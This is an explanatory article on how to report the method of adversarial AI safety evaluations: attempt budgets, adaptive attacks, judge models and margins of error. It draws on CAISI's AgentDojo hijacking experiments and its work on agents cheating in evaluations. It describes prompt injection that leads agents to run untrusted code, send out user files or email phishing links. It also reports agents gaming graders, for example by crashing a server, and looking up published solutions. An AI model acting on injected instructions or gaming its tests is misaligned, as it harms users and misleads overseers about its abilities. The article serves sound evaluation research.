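# Declaring the method of an AI safety evaluation: attempts, adaptivity, judges and model calls

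## What an attack success rate measures

In an adversarial safety evaluation, testers try to make an AI system do what its developer wants it to refuse. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside organisations run them to check the developers' claims. The practice is also called red teaming, or jailbreaking when the aim is to get a chatbot past its refusals. Some red teaming only looks for examples, so a single unexpected harmful answer is useful even if it rarely occurs. Other evaluations produce a number, usually an attack success rate, which readers use to decide whether a safeguard works or which of two models resists attack better. That number depends on several choices the evaluators made, and published reports often omit some of them.

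### From a goal to a rate

The evaluators begin with a list of goals, each a harmful request or malicious task that the system should refuse, such as a request for help building a phishing website. The system under test, called the target, may be a bare language model or a product with filters and tools around the model. The attacker writes inputs meant to make the target carry out the goal. The attacker can be a person, a program or another language model.

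An attempt is one complete try at a goal. It may be a single message or a conversation of several turns, and it ends in an output. The judge then decides whether that output counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for set phrases or, in many evaluations, a language model with written instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a stated policy. Evaluators want to know the expert's ruling, but they count the judge's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong.

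The attack success rate is the share judged successful, and evaluators have to report what it is a share of. For example, an invented evaluation has 200 goals and one target. An attacker model writes up to ten attempts per goal, and work on a goal stops at the first attempt that a judge model marks as a success. The judge finds a success for 46 of the 200 goals, and the report's headline is 23%.

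The 23% is a share of goals. The 154 goals without a success used all ten attempts each, for a total of 1,540, and the other 46 took between one and ten each. The whole run therefore contained between 1,586 and 2,000 attempts, of which 46 succeeded, so the share of *attempts* that succeeded lies between 2.3% and 2.9%. A report could honestly call either the share of goals or the share of attempts "the attack success rate". Chouldechova and colleagues call the term misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while most published rates give a share of goals. In the papers they reviewed, the definition was often ambiguous, and the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

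### Why the same input gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Each token influences the ones after it, so a single different draw near the beginning can turn a refusal into an answer.

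Temperature 0 often doesn't remove the variation, though in theory it should. In a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines described sending a large open model the same harmless prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

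The answers differ because of rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so a long sum changes slightly when the order of addition changes. That order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which the user can neither see nor control. A tiny difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens that were almost tied. When the researchers switched to software that keeps the order the same under any load, all 1,000 answers matched. Their software was slower, however. In a separate trial, a job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 seconds with the best version of theirs.

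Whether a model refuses a request can also vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the random draws). A judge model classified the replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one kind of verdict across the 20 settings. At temperature 0 alone, the share was still 5% to 12%, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For one model, inconsistent judging alone accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes. Verdicts were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly changed for requests about self-harm. Larsen tested only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

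When an evaluation allows several attempts per goal, a request that fails once may succeed when the attacker sends it again unchanged. More attempts therefore tend to raise the attack success rate, even if the attacker learns nothing between them.

### Repeating, reproducing, comparing

Someone who wants an evaluation to be "reproducible" may want to repeat the exact run, reach the same finding with a new run, or compare the result with another system's. Each of these requires different information.

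The standard terms for repeating a study are of limited help here, so it is safer to describe what the second team does. *Artifact Review and Badging*, the guide to checking published research from the computing society ACM, defines repeatability as researchers being able to repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original materials, and replicability means that it does so with its own materials. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM swapped its meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" that year to match other fields, but *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) notes that usage still differs between disciplines. According to *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025), an attempt to repeat a study of commercial language models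 fits neither of ACM's terms for independent checks, because the models change and the original materials are incomplete.

Exact repetition means sending the same inputs and getting the same outputs. In the invented evaluation, the same 46 goals would succeed, on the same attempts and with the same wording. To repeat it exactly, a second team needs every stored prompt, the exact version of each model, all the sampling settings and control over the machines that run the models. Outside evaluators who reach a model through its provider's service do not have that control.

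Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether a judge model gives the same ranking when it receives the same request twice. They sent 100 requests to rank ten candidates through a provider's shared service, then sent identical requests the next day. The ranking changed in 22 cases, although everything they could see in the provider's records stayed the same. The delay probably didn't cause the changes. In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed about as often (80.5%) as repeats on different days (80.0%), and services from four providers all showed similar instability. A full ranking is a strict test, though, because one swapped pair counts as a failure. The top-ranked candidate stayed the same in about 95% of cases, and a safety judge's yes-or-no verdict should also be more stable than a ranking of ten.

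Zhu and Zhang want reports to state how much of the model and the system running it the evaluators had fixed. If the evaluators knew only the model's name, the result describes how the service behaved during the test. A dated version from the provider fixes the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, but the provider can still change the software and hardware that run it. Evaluators who host the model themselves can fix those too, but they still have to test for exact repetition before they claim it. In one self-hosted set-up, agreement between repeats fell from about 99% on a quiet server to about 89% on a busy one.

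Reproducing a finding requires less. A second team reruns the evaluation under the same rules and expects a rate close to 23%, though the attack will probably succeed on a somewhat different set of goals. The team doesn't need the original random draws, but it does need the procedure: the goals, how the attacker works, the limit on attempts and the judge's instructions. It also needs some idea of how much the rate varies by chance, which differs widely between tests. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of a chatbot benchmark, rerunning the judge unchanged on the same answers changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, but these changes largely cancelled out, so the total moved by only about one point.

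Repeated runs of the same evaluation can produce different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of a 95-task test for models that use software tools, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% under the same set-up. The models under test took new paths through the tasks on every run, and the judge worked from newly written criteria. The spread may well be unusually wide, because this was a test of ability, not safety, and few safety judges rewrite their criteria for every run. But the target and judge in the invented evaluation can also vary from run to run, and it adds an attacker model that can vary too. With only one run, nobody can tell how much of the 23% is due to chance.

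Two attack success rates may each be easy to reproduce but still measure different things, which makes comparing them a problem. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with an old treatment's three-year rate, which nobody would do to judge the new one. They found a similar mistake in a published study of attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The researchers got the 89% by collecting 392 responses to each request and submitting the most promising one to the judge, but they generated only one response per request for the 31%. The gap may be due more to the number of responses than to the quality of the methods.

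Two rates can be compared only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each rate measures its quantity accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues treat these as separate conditions and require both. For comparisons between systems, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends holding the tasks, the scoring and the budget fixed. This is sound advice but not quite enough, since the same judge may make more errors on one target's answers than on another's. Two rates can be comparable even if neither run could be repeated word for word.

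### What 23% leaves open

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an attack success rate is not a property of the model alone, though people tend to read it that way. The rate also depends on how the evaluators try to draw out harmful behaviour, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker they assume and the sampling. A change in any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, conclude that organisations use different attempt budgets, judges and reporting conventions, which makes it hard to compare models across their reports.

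A declaration is the part of a report that states such choices in fixed fields. Four of the fields answer these questions:

- Attempt budget: how many attempts could each goal receive, and what ended the work on a goal early?
- Adaptivity: how far did the attacker change the attack in response to the target, its defences or earlier results?
- Judge identity: which person, program or model gave the verdicts, and under what instructions, settings and threshold?
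- Upstream calls: how many requests did the evaluation send to model services, counting those for the target, the attacker, the judge and any filter?

A reader who sees only the headline of the invented evaluation, 46 of 200 goals, or 23%, can conclude that some judge counted a success for 46 of the goals on this list. If even a few of those verdicts are right, the target's safeguards can fail. It is much less certain whether the 23% also reflects the target's behaviour in ordinary use. For that inference, Kaur requires a large enough sample, test inputs that resemble real ones, and results that hold beyond the particular items in the test.

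Readers can't tell from the headline whether the attacker would have succeeded on forty goals or on four with a single attempt per goal. The attacker model may have read each refusal before it tried again, or it may have sent ten texts written in advance. A human expert might reject some of the 46 successes, and might find harmful answers among the 154 goals that the judge counted as failures. Readers also can't tell whether the run took five thousand requests to model services or fifty thousand, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat it or to estimate what a real attacker would have to spend. If another laboratory reports 15% for its own model, that model may be harder to attack, or the laboratory may have stopped after three attempts.

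## The case for declaring methods in CAISI's evaluation work

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has measured how much two of these choices, the number of attempts and the adaptation of the attack, can change a success rate. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It tests AI models and writes voluntary guidance for other evaluators. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published its work on evaluation methods as CAISI.

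### Hijacking an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account or a command line, to carry out tasks for a user. It has to read emails, files and web pages written by other people, and the model receives this material in the same input as its instructions. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

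The experiments in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings where people might use an agent: Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate user task and comes across data containing an attack, which tries to make it carry out a second, malicious task called the injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. The experiments targeted an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

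CAISI's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios and adding injection tasks that instruct the agent to run a program from an untrusted source, send out the user's files in bulk or email phishing links to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent often followed these instructions too. CAISI published its modified framework, so "tested with AgentDojo" can now refer to either the original version or CAISI's.

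The strongest existing attack succeeded against this version of Claude in only 11% of cases. CAISI then organised a red team with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on a random selection of Workspace user tasks and tested them on held-out Workspace tasks, where the strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. If the team had tested the attacks on the tasks it used to write them, a high success rate might have meant only that the attacks fitted those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team hadn't written them for.

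An evaluator who ran only the existing attacks could honestly have reported 11% for a model that a determined attacker could hijack most of the time. It is less clear how much of the increase came from adapting the attacks to Claude, because the new attacks may have been stronger against models in general. CAISI would have had to try them on other models to separate the two explanations. CAISI also doesn't report how many attacks the red team tried or how many user tasks the team held back. If the team picked the strongest attack by its score on the held-back tasks, 81% slightly overstates how well that attack would do on new tasks, though this could hardly account for a gap of 70 percentage points.

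CAISI also tested the effect of repetition. AgentDojo, like many frameworks, normally tries each attack once. With one attempt, the average success rate across five injection tasks was 57%. When CAISI repeated the same attacks 25 times against the same target, the average rose to 80%, presumably because an attack now counted as successful if any of the 25 attempts worked.

The five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Their success rates varied widely around the 57% average. The agent often ran a malicious script, which can enable many further attacks, but it seldom completed the theft of files. CAISI warns against dismissing the theft because of its low success rate, since even one success would do serious damage.

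Anthropic has replaced this model several times since, so these percentages are not a sound basis for judging a current one. They are still good evidence about method, because they show how much the same model's score can vary when evaluators change the attack or the number of attempts.

### Agents that cheat in evaluations

Evaluators can also unknowingly affect a result through the conditions in which a model works. In a 2025 write-up for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman describe searching the records of the centre's earlier agent evaluations for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the model's score no longer reflects the intended skill. The evaluations tested ability, so a high score indicated a capable model, unlike a high attack success rate, which indicates a vulnerable one.

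CAISI found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, some agents searched the web for published solutions and succeeded that way in 0.3% of the records. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents have to attack a server through one specified flaw. In 4.8% of the records, the agent achieved the required effect another way, such as by overloading the server, and the scoring program counted a success. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, contamination accounted for 0.1% of the records and grader gaming for 0.2%. All four figures are lower bounds.

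On some benchmarks, a few models did most of the cheating, and averages don't show this. CAISI ran 498 SWE-bench tasks once with each model and found five cases of grader gaming, all by OpenAI's o4-mini (1% of its tasks). A scoring error that favours one model distorts a comparison more than an error that raises every score equally.

CAISI had too many evaluation transcripts for its staff to read, so it had language models read them first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains the procedure. Three different reviewer models each receive a transcript, the agent's score, information about the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each reviewer gives any cheating it finds a confidence score from 1 to 10, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported cases whose scores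 averaged at least 5, so a case scored 9, 3 and 2 would not be reported. Staff then checked by hand every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported.

The reviewer models act as a judge, and their verdicts depended heavily on their instructions. They had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had solved its task, so CAISI began to tell them. They also flagged legitimate solutions as cheating until CAISI showed them the intended ones. Where reviewers disagreed, staff often found an unclear rule and rewrote it. CAISI explains what the instructions contain and gives the scale and the threshold, so another team could copy the method. However, it doesn't name the three models, so that team couldn't rebuild the same judge.

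CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. Nobody had declared this difference, and the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preference. CAISI found out only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted, and a reader with just the scores could not have known. The effect on the scores may have been small, since CAISI found only two tasks that a model had solved by looking up newer code, and the model was OpenAI's o3 both times, but nobody could have estimated the effect before learning of the difference.

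CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline. It recommends that evaluators share their transcripts. If commercial secrecy or a private test set prevents this, it recommends that they share at least the evaluation's configuration and how they checked for cheating.

### What NIST's draft guidance covers

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. An automated benchmark is a set of test items that software scores without a person judging each answer. CAISI's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI took comments until the end of March and had apparently not issued a final version by July, when an international guide still linked to the draft.

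The draft's nine practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, reviews these practices and says that CAISI wants evaluators to document the settings of their protocol, meaning the procedures that lead to a score. Other sources give examples of these settings. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known organisation that campaigns for independent safety checks on agents, mentions limits on an agent's tokens, time or cost and rules for when it should stop. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language news article, mentions temperature, reasoning effort and a sample limit of 500,000 weighted tokens per agent. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*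 (2026) describes internet access as an especially consequential setting.

The draft's settings include the number of trials per test item, which CAISI treats mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, according to the Princeton University researchers. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. They ran benchmarks more than 500 times on 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that an agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. Two agents can have the same average score even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different ones each time. Developers can work on the first agent's known weaknesses, but they can't predict where the second will fail.

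A trial in this sense differs from an attempt. Evaluators repeat a trial to get a better estimate of the same average, whereas the invented evaluation allows up to ten attempts to give the attacker more chances to succeed. A second trial would mean running a goal again from the beginning, with a new allowance of ten attempts. An evaluator who followed the draft and reported "one trial per item" could leave readers unable to tell how many attempts the attacker was allowed.

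In its draft, CAISI suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want CAISI to go further and treat transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety. Using transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores didn't show.

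Evaluators should also qualify their claims. For the invented evaluation, "the target complies with 23% of harmful requests" would be too broad. A better claim is that for 46 of 200 goals, an attacker model with up to ten attempts per goal got at least one response that the judge counted as a success.

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 mainly for measuring what models can do, although the Princeton researchers note that CAISI also applies many of the practices to properties such as robustness. CAISI expects to issue guidance on other types of evaluation later. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the AI 800-2 draft but explicitly excludes red-team testing, even when automated. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United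 Kingdom. CAISI hosted some of the discussions behind the network's work on automated evaluation and described the early consensus as close to its own efforts (CAISI, 2026).

Several of the network's requests would nevertheless suit an attack evaluation. It asks evaluators to report how many trials they ran and how they combined them into a score, since counting an item as solved if any trial succeeds measures something different from averaging the trials. It also asks them to keep the judge's logs and check a representative sample of its verdicts against human ones. They should record every change they make while tuning a test, and tune on different items from those used for the final score, much as CAISI's red team did. If they tried to bypass a model's safeguards, they should describe the methods and the effects. But the network asks for this so that evaluators can measure a model's abilities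 without refusals interfering, and it doesn't explain how to measure the safeguards themselves.

In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil society groups describe a test of racial bias in housing recommendations. The alliance found that the evaluation stops working if the provider of the judge model withdraws it. The groups want evaluators to document in advance how they would replace the judge, and they ask for red teaming and human review alongside automated benchmarks.

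### What a margin of error includes

In February 2026, CAISI and another part of NIST published a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, of which the test contains only a sample.

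Generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy need different margins of error. Suppose a test has *n* questions, each with *k* independent trials. Let *B* be the variance between questions, which is large if some are much harder than others, and let *W* be the average variance within a question, which is large if the model often gets different results on the same one. For generalized accuracy, the square of the standard error is (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*. For benchmark accuracy it is only *W*/(*kn*), because the questions are fixed and choosing them adds no uncertainty. More trials per question reduce the part due to *W* in both cases, but only more questions reduce the part due to *B*.

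The same reasoning applies to the invented evaluation, with goals in place of questions and a full run of up to ten attempts as one trial. After one run, *B* and *W* together come to 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.177. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points for the generalized rate, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 29%. This assumes the 200 goals are like a random sample of the harmful requests that matter, which evaluators can seldom show. The interval for these 200 goals alone would be narrower, but evaluators can't tell by how much from a single run because it doesn't separate *B* from *W*.

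Keller and colleagues tested the generalized linear mixed model, a method that makes better use of the data. It treats each result as depending on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the results of many AI models on many questions. They applied it to 22 AI models and three benchmarks. It gave similar scores to simple averaging, often with narrower intervals, but it depends on more assumptions. In its summary of the report, NIST gives an example of what averages miss. The AI models scored about 83% both on questions about tables and on questions about logical fallacies, but their answers to a given question were more consistent when it was about tables. NIST concludes that evaluators should choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions.

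However, a margin of error doesn't cover differences in method. Suppose the other laboratory's 15% also came from 200 goals, drawn separately from the same kind of requests. The gap of 8 percentage points would then have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 15.6, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the interval doesn't account for whether the other laboratory stopped after three attempts instead of ten.

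### From the evidence to an argument

CAISI doesn't argue in these publications for declaring the attempt budget, adaptivity, judge identity and upstream calls as a set. Nor do its announcement of AI 800-2 or the comments on the draft mention such a list. But its work supports an argument for declaring a choice:

1. The choice can change the reported result even when the target stays the same.
2. Readers can't infer the choice from the result or from common practice.
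3. Readers need to know the choice in order to use the result as the report invites them to, for example to compare two models.
4. Therefore the report must state the choice.

All of the guidance is voluntary, so the "must" is a standard of good reporting, not a legal duty. The third premise also limits the "must", because the attempt budget matters much less when a red team is only looking for examples of failure.

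The argument is strongest for the attempt budget, which takes only a few words to state. Readers cannot tell from CAISI's 80% figure alone that reaching it took 25 attempts, and those who know AgentDojo would wrongly assume a single attempt because that is common practice.

Declaring the method works for adaptivity too, though a single word such as "adaptive" wouldn't be enough. The increase from 11% to 81% came after a skilled team wrote attacks for one model, but an evaluator who changed a few words after each refusal could also call their testing adaptive. Readers need to know what the attackers could learn about the target and how long they kept trying.

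CAISI's evidence for declaring the judge is less direct. The hijacking experiments didn't compare judges, and the cheating cases come from tests of ability. CVE-Bench's scoring program overstated the model's skill when it accepted a crashed server as a success, whereas a judge in a safety evaluation can make a target look either weaker or stronger than it is. In both cases, though, the result depends on what the scorer accepts. Larsen's test of refusals gives more direct evidence, because its judge model sometimes changed its verdict on the same kind of reply.

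Upstream calls don't fit the first premise well. The number of requests mostly follows from other choices, such as how many attempts the evaluators allowed and how many models voted on each answer. Two runs with identical settings could use different numbers of calls and still produce the same rate. The argument does apply to a limit on calls or tokens, as it does to the attempt budget, because the limit can end an attempt before it succeeds. Without such a limit, the reason to declare the count is to help estimate costs.

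The fixed fields should cover only choices that evaluators control and that can have large effects for the purpose of the report. Other details can go in configuration files and logs. Without this limit, the argument for declaring methods would cover too much, because the wording of a prompt, the company that runs the model and even the load on its servers can change a result, and readers can't infer any of them. A report that had to state every such detail would be impractical to write. Based on CAISI's own numbers, the attempt budget and the attacker's adaptivity clearly belong in the fields. Internet access should also have a field in tests of agents. Its known effect on SWE-bench was small, but it could be much larger on a test with published answers.

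Standardising these choices would reduce the need to declare them, but would not remove it in adversarial testing. If every evaluation used the same attempt budget and judge, evaluators could name the standard and readers could infer the rest. CAISI favours something like this for agent benchmarks and wants benchmark developers to specify whether models should have internet access and which rules the prompts should state. In its hijacking experiments, however, a fixed set of attacks would have produced the 11%, and model developers can train against any attack that becomes standard. Evaluators can standardise the budget and the scoring, but they need to adapt the attack to the target and then describe how they did it. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a later NIST draft, gives organisations a method for designing their own assessments, and readers can infer even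 less from the name of a test that one organisation designed for itself.

Declaring a choice also doesn't correct for its effect on the score. Once CAISI knew about the difference in internet access, it could see that the SWE-bench scores came from different conditions, but it couldn't convert one score into the other without running the test again. Evaluators can also declare only what they recognise as a choice. SWE-bench had a loophole that let agents look ahead in a project's version history and find the repair they were supposed to write. No report would have had a field for it, because evaluators didn't know it existed. People could measure its effect on earlier results only because the benchmark's maintainers had kept and published the submission logs.

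## How to declare the attempt budget

The invented evaluation allowed up to ten attempts per goal. A second team can use that number only if the report also defines an attempt, gives the conditions for stopping work on a goal, and shows how the success rate rose with the number of attempts.

### What counts as one attempt

Evaluators use several units that are easy to mistake for one another:

- A turn is one message to the target and its reply.
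- A sample is one response drawn from the target for a given input.
- A search branch, or stream, is a series of revisions in which the attacker builds each version on the one before. An attacker can run several branches side by side.
- A restart is a fresh beginning after the attacker abandons a branch.
- A trial is a run of the whole evaluation.

An attack's budget depends on the unit used to count it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that repeatedly rewords a request. It ran five branches of up to five rewordings each, so it could draw up to 25 responses from the target, but only the last version from each branch went forward to the final selection. A report could truthfully give the budget as 5 or as 25. Another attack in the study used 250 optimisation steps to compute a string of characters to add to the request, then drew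 a single response, so its budget in responses was one.

The clearest unit for the attempt budget is an output that the final judge could have counted as a success, because each one gives the attacker a chance to succeed. The report should give the number of target responses separately. Neither number measures how much computation went into an attempt, which should be reported through the count of upstream calls.

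*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluators of programming ability who treat the test cases for one program as separate attempts to write it. A program that passes nine of its ten tests is still one attempt, and so is a response that a judge checks against ten criteria.

Repeated samples are also not always separate attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a set of stored responses that all came from the model but amounted to one attempt copied many times, because nothing in the set-up varied between draws. The prompt, the target or its defences must contain some randomness. To check for this problem, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses for each goal by the number of draws, then reporting the median over all goals. In its main experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A value near 0.1 for ten draws would mean that the attacker had only one attempt.

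The letter *k* can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. It usually stands for the number of chances an attack has to succeed, so a larger *k* raises the success rate. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) instead use it for the number of harmful verdicts in a row that a prompt must receive, which means the rate falls as *k* grows. They also run each attack from five random seeds, which are repeated trials rather than extra attempts.

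### The formula for repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt at a goal has the same probability *p* of success and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The attacker gets at least one success unless every attempt fails, which gives:

P(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

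With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400.

The formula applies to a single goal. If evaluators insert an average over many goals, the result is too high unless all the goals are equally hard. Suppose two goals have an average success probability of 4% per attempt. If both are at 4%, each has a 33.5% chance of being achieved within ten attempts. If one is at 8% and the other at zero, their chances are 56.6% and zero, which average only 28.3%. Extra attempts can't achieve the impossible goal, and many of them are made after the easier one has already been achieved. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is concave in *p*, so the average of its values is lower than its value at the average.

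Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this against records of repeated attacks on 2024 models with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the success rate approached 100% exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts approached it much more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts, because a small group of prompts had very low success probabilities. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt worked on it within the budget, so it had no such group and its average rose faster.

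### Two cases where the formula overshoots

CAISI's hijacking experiment had an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had succeeded with a probability of 57% on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion.

The five malicious tasks varied widely in difficulty. Four tasks with an average success rate of 71% and a fifth that never succeeded would produce both of CAISI's averages. The real split was probably less clear-cut, but some of the attacks must have had very little chance of succeeding on any one attempt. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 0.4% chance of failing 25 times in a row, while one that works 1% of the time has a 78% chance.

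In the invented evaluation, the first attempt succeeded on 8 of the 200 goals (4%). The formula then predicts a success rate of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 33.5%, after ten attempts. That would be 67 goals, but the judge counted 46 (23%). Differences in difficulty between goals can explain the whole gap. If 61 goals each had a 13% chance of success per attempt and the other 139 had no chance, the evaluators would expect about 8 successes at the first attempt and 46 within ten.

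The formula also fails when attempts are adaptive. An attacker that reads each refusal before trying again may have a 1% chance of success at first and a 10% chance later. It may also get stuck on an idea that doesn't work, or make the target more likely to refuse if the attempts share a conversation. Because *p* can change between attempts, the chance of success within *k* attempts becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ), where each *p* is the chance at that attempt given that all the earlier ones failed. The later values can't be calculated from the first.

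Recording the attempt on which the attacker first achieved each goal gives some evidence about which explanation is right. If the attempts are independent, the attacker tends to achieve the easy goals first, so the success rate among the remaining goals should decline. In the invented evaluation, it fell from 4.0% on the first attempt (8 of 200 goals) to 3.6% on the second (7 of the remaining 192) and 1.3% on the tenth (2 of the remaining 156). A clear rise would have suggested that the attacker was learning, but the decline doesn't rule learning out, because the loss of the easy goals could hide its effect.

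### Estimating smaller budgets from a full record

Evaluators who make the same number of attempts at every goal, whether or not an earlier one succeeded, can estimate the success rate at any smaller budget. Suppose they made ten attempts at a goal and two succeeded. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, and 56 of these contain only failures. The estimated chance of success within five attempts is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For *n* attempts with *c* successes, the general form is:

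1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and *n* must be at least *k*. Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator for programming tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It is unbiased, meaning right on average, because any *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The fraction in the estimator is the share of all possible choices of *k* attempts in which every attempt failed. The evaluators calculate the estimate for each goal separately and then take the mean, so the goals don't have to be equally hard.

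Putting the observed rate of 2 in 10 into the simple formula gives 67% instead of 78%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value, and that some of the gap remains even when *n* is more than five times *k*.

The proof assumes that the evaluators fixed *n* in advance. If they stop working on a goal at the first success, *n* depends on the results, and the last attempt at every broken goal is always a success. For a goal with a true success rate of 10% per attempt and a maximum of ten attempts, the estimator would then put the chance of success in one attempt at 23.5% on average, more than twice the true figure. In the invented evaluation, it would give 8.9% for a single attempt, although only 4% of the goals were broken on the first attempt. The estimator doesn't suit adaptive attempts either, because it treats the first attempt and the tenth as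 interchangeable.

With early stopping, evaluators can simply count how many goals had fallen by each attempt. This works for any budget up to the maximum, and for adaptive attacks too. The invented evaluation gives:

| Attempts allowed | Goals with a success | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 200 | 4.0% | 1% to 7% |
| 3 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 6% to 15% |
| 5 | 31 of 200 | 15.5% | 10% to 21% |
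| 10 | 46 of 200 | 23.0% | 17% to 29% |

If the other laboratory stopped after three attempts, the right comparison for its 15% is 10.5%, not 23%. Its model would then look somewhat easier to attack instead of harder, but with 200 goals on each side, the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

### What ends the work on a goal

When success rates are low, stopping at the first success saves few attempts, and it is usually worth making them all. The invented evaluation used 1,739 of a possible 2,000 attempts, a saving of only 13%, because most of the attempts went to goals on which the attack never succeeded. With 261 more attempts, the evaluators could have had a full record, used the estimator and seen which goals the attack achieved once and which it achieved nearly every time. Early stopping saves far more when an attack succeeds at the first or second attempt on most goals.

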